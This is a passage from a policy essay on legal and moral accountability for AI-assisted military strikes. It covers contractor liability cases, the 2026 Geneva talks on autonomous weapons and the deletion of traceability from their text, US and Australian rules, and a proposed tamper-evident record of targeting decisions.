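Since American law bars most claims against the government over combat, a bereaved family might sue the company that supplied the software. It would face the government contractor defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show three things:

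1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government may choose a riskier design for military reasons, and that suppliers who had to pay for that choice would raise their prices to cover the cost. The third condition removes the incentive for suppliers to keep quiet about a danger. Suppliers remain liable for equipment that departs from its specifications, for dangers they concealed, and for features the government never chose. For example, the Court said that an official who orders stock helicopters by model number has not decided which way the hatch should open.

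A language model fits these conditions badly. No official specified the billions of numbers in Claude, so a family could compare it to the stock helicopter. The supplier would reply that the Pentagon tests each version before approving it. In 1989 a federal appeals court held in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* that a rubber stamp does not count as approval, so the defence would depend heavily on what the testers examined. On the third condition, Amodei's emails would be good evidence that Anthropic had warned about autonomous weapons, but they would not help the company if it had failed to disclose a fault in how Claude summarises target files.

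A supplier that fails to meet these conditions may still escape liability because the deaths happened in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of the people killed sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It held that in combat the government owes no duty of care to the people it directs force against, even by mistake, and that allowing a claim against the manufacturers would create such a duty. A court that followed this ruling would probably dismiss a case from Minab before anyone had to disclose what the software displayed.

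Suppliers can be criminally liable, but only if they know a great deal about how their product is used. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying poison gas to Auschwitz while knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted their technician, who had no power to influence or stop the supply. For most kinds of assistance, the Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A company that sells software for analysing intelligence falls far short of that standard.

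### Whether the designer's share reduces the commander's

Holding designers responsible does not by itself reduce a commander's responsibility, though some commanders might welcome such a rule because it would give them somebody else to blame. As in the example of the town with rocket stores, a commander who knows a program's error rate and bombs its targets without checking them is reckless. If the maker conceals the rate, much of the blame moves to the maker, because the commander was deceived. If the maker never measured the rate and the commander never asked for it, both are at fault, and neither can use the other as an excuse.

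If makers must test their models and disclose the results, commanders lose the excuse that they didn't know a model's flaws. But Sparrow's view that a warning passes the risk to the buyer is too lenient on makers. A company that sells to a customer it expects to ignore its warning also does wrong, so it has good reason to refuse the sale rather than rely on the warning.

Dilution of responsibility is a greater danger in practice than in principle. An air force could refer the relatives to the company, and the company could truthfully reply that the air force has all the records. An inquiry should therefore start with the officer who approved the strike and work back towards the maker. There it will need the names of individuals, because "Anthropic", like "the army", doesn't identify a person. Companies can supply names when they have to. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public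 sector both gave Lin's court sworn accounts of how Claude works. Investigators could ask who signed off the tests and what that person told the Pentagon, but only the Pentagon could show them what its officers had asked Claude and how it had answered.

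## Rules that require a responsible human

A government that wants someone to answer for a wrongful death can require its armed forces to name a responsible person, exercise some human judgment before a strike, or keep a record from which others can reconstruct the decision. Armed forces can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. Most existing rules require some human judgment, but few require a named person. In September 2026, diplomats deleted the traceability requirement from the main international text.

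### What the Geneva drafts demanded

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One of them, cited in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, was that humans must retain responsibility for decisions about using these weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

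From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows what its members had provisionally accepted by 18 December. States "must ensure individual accountability", partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, but they don't have to record the name of a responsible person beforehand. States must also have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents. An armed force could meet this requirement without letting outsiders read its investigation, and the Minab families have so far had only an investigation of that kind.

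The December text is more specific about judgment. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should provide by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and someone should be able to switch it off in time. An inspector can check a six-hour limit, for example, against a flight log. It is harder to check whether control was "self-aware", as Pope Leo asks. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clauses on responsibility but argued that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

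The draft report of July 2026 included traceability, which the December text had not mentioned. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons function. This Geneva requirement corresponds to Leo's demand that people be able to retrace decisions.

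### Fifteen hours of deletions

The experts could adopt their report only by consensus, so any state could block it. In the final week the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, conceded that some delegations did not consider the terms in paragraph 39 settled in humanitarian law. He tried to save the paragraph by explaining what the terms meant. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, shows that South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept his draft. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package.

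American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

The group adopted the resulting text in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer included traceability, explainability, predictability, reliability, ethical considerations or the references to design and development. An earlier version had covered all international law, but the adopted text referred only to humanitarian law. The Washington Post also found that the two delegations had removed a requirement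 for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

The complaint about vocabulary has some merit. "Explainable" could mean a one-line reason on a screen or an account of every number in a neural network. But traceability is easier to define, as a list of things to save, and the delegations could have done so. The loss of "design and development" also matters because it takes attention away from the engineers and buyers at the start of the chain. However, in den Bosch says the adopted text still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life.

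The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Türkiye stated its understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate also said that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data. France listed how to implement accountability in practice among the subjects that experts still had to discuss.

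### Why decision support is left out

Even the July draft would not have covered most of the strikes described in earlier sections. The December text defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Lavender and Maven have no weapon attached, and people approved the targets. The Tomahawks that hit the Minab school flew to preset coordinates.

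In September, Robert in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the final description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This would probably cover a Patriot battery even in manual mode. The description makes an exception where the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. The exception does not apply if they specify only a category, such as tanks, and the system finds the tanks.

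In another United Nations transcript, one delegation defended the exception by arguing that a human who has determined the target has already made "the critical targeting judgment". That is true of a gunner who has identified a tank and fires a guided missile at it, but doubtful for an officer who has approved a program's suggestion in 20 seconds, since that officer determined the target only formally. The December text asks states to reduce automation bias, but only in autonomous weapons.

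SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states might be missing a chance to align their talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Part of that discussion takes place at the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, whose documents are voluntary. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 document. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor.

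### The Red Cross proposal

In a position paper of late 2025, summarised by Owuamanam on the committee's blog, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and strictly regulate the rest. These rules would reduce how often anyone has to measure human judgment.

Its August 2026 working paper proposed wording for two further rules. One would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects such as a civilian bus, which is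 a target only while it carries troops, who may get off before the weapon strikes.

Under the second rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack the warehouse in the original example, which is a target only because of what the enemy keeps in it. An inspector could check compliance by reading the weapon's target profile. But both rules concern autonomous weapons, so an analyst could still find the warehouse with AI and send a crewed aircraft to bomb it.

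### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The experts' report went to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's position at the preparatory meeting that September. Russia held that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

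The United States called the agreement on control and human judgment a critical advance. It wanted a multi-year mandate for more technical work, along with voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions at the conference.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria had said in September that yet another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch summarised the case for new rules in March, saying that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and that supporters of a treaty believe this leaves gaps in accountability.

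Russia and the United States are right that an army must already verify its targets, whatever technology it uses. But the law of war does not expressly require an army to keep a record from which an outsider could reconstruct an attack. The deleted words on traceability would have been a first step toward requiring one.

A majority of the convention's 128 parties want a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them parties. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025, though voting for a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty.

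*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed on the last night of the talks. The week had begun with majority support for negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether to make it binding.

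The verb in the Geneva mandate matters less than the mandate's failure to specify a convention. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and this led to a treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, and after two years of drafting, either Russia or the United States can prevent it from becoming law. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the mandate a significant step forward, but that will be true only if the two countries change their positions.

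### American and Australian rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum level, so a commander's decision to switch the weapon on may be enough to comply.

The directive is stricter about procedure. For many new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve development and three must approve fielding. An investigator would therefore have the names of the officials who approved a weapon, but they may have done so years before any particular strike.

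In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Washington Post investigation. The 2023 version calls for human judgment in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The update will show whether the administration wants to drop that language from US policy too, after its diplomats helped to delete it in Geneva.

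The directive governs weapons, so it does not cover a headquarters platform such as Maven. The Pentagon's traceability principle, one of five ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020 for AI in combat and elsewhere, is broader. Under it, relevant staff should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit. The principle mainly covers how engineers built a system. An auditor could find all of Maven's design documents in order and still not know what an officer saw before approving the Minab school as a target. The old target database that held the false entry contains no AI, so the principle would not apply to it.

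Australia's approach is to name an Accountable Officer. Naming someone could have helped at Minab, where each of two offices may have been unsure whether updating the entry was its job. But the officer needs access to the test results and the power to withdraw the system. Without these, the armed force has only chosen in advance who will be its moral crumple zone, the person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

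*Law at the Speed of AI* discusses the Accountable Officer's place in the chain of command and proposes a registry that ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check a system's legal authority each time the system acts, and the registered owner could revoke that authority. But a legal person can be a company or a ministry, so a military registry would also have to list human beings.

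### The Shenzhen exchange

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

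Bessent's wording is broad enough to cover decision support, unlike the Geneva text. But an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is also "involved", and without a written commitment neither government can hold the other to a stricter standard.

### What a decision record should contain

An armed force could adopt a useful record-keeping rule without waiting for a treaty. The strikes in Gaza and at Minab suggest what each record should contain.

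| Entry | What to save | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The source and date of each item, and who last checked it | Whether a "revalidated" target rests on old images |
| Software | The model version, the threshold and other settings, and anything the officer typed | Who lowered a threshold, and which version to test |
| Output | The exact recommendation, its confidence, and the error rate in tests at that confidence | What the officer could have known about the risk |
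| Warnings | Each alert, who dismissed it and why | Whether somebody took the risk knowingly |
| Review | What was on the screen, which files the officer opened, and for how long | Whether the approval involved any judgment |
| Decision | The names of those who advised, objected and approved, with times | Who decided, and who tried to stop it |
| Result | The civilians harmed, compared with the estimate | Whether the estimates need correcting |
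| Access | Who may inspect the record, and who has done so | Whether anyone outside the command has seen it |

A confidence score is useful only if somebody has checked it against results. If a program rates 200 buildings as 90 percent likely to be rocket stores, about 180 of them should be. If checks confirm only 140, the officer's screen should show 70 percent instead. Review time can also mislead, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it, so the list of images the officer opened is better evidence of review.

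Somebody might also alter a record after a strike goes wrong. The system can guard against this by computing a hash of each record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each new record includes the hash of the previous one, so an altered record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Every day the armed force sends the latest hash to an inspector outside the chain of command. The inspector learns nothing about the targets from the hash, but can use it years later to confirm that the earlier records have not changed. The inspector cannot tell from the hash whether an entry was true when somebody wrote it. Strikes might also be missing from the file, so the inspector should compare the number of records with the number of weapons fired.

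The records would be easy to store. At 50 megabytes for each of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, they would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### Secrecy, speed and an enemy who ignores the rules

A complete set of records would be valuable to a spy, so different readers should see different parts of it. Cleared inspectors from outside the command that carried out the strike could see everything, a parliamentary committee could see names, dates and conclusions, and relatives could receive an account that leaves out the sources. Türkiye's concern about source code is easier to meet, since investigators mostly need to know what the program displayed and what the officer did next. If they have to test the model, they can use the military's own computers.

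Speed is a serious objection to requiring human judgment but a weak one to requiring records, because software can save nearly every entry by itself. If officers had to type a reason for dismissing an alert on every one of 340 targets a day, at 30 seconds each, the work would take less than three hours. Examining the evidence takes much longer. Nobody can review each shot of a battery that has seconds to stop a rocket, so its record should show who decided to switch to automatic fire, for what area and period, and which friendly aircraft were due to pass. A building that has been on a target list since before the war needs no such exception, because there is time to review the evidence. A sensible rule would set the amount of review by the time available and require somebody to explain in writing why time was short.

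The possibility that an enemy will ignore the rules is an argument against both Leo's ban and requiring human judgment for every shot. It is a poor argument against keeping records, because logging a missile does not slow it down. An army also benefits from finding its own errors. At Minab, the United States used two Tomahawks, worth roughly four million dollars, on a building of no military value.

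Commanders have another reason to dislike such records, because prosecutors can use a log of who dismissed a warning to convict that person. Officers who know this may raise their doubts by telephone or avoid opening a doubtful file. An armed force can discourage officers from avoiding files by treating an unopened file as a failure to review the target. It is harder to stop them from raising doubts by telephone. Protecting people who promptly report their own honest mistakes, as civil aviation often does, may help, while leaving those who knowingly took the risk open to prosecution.
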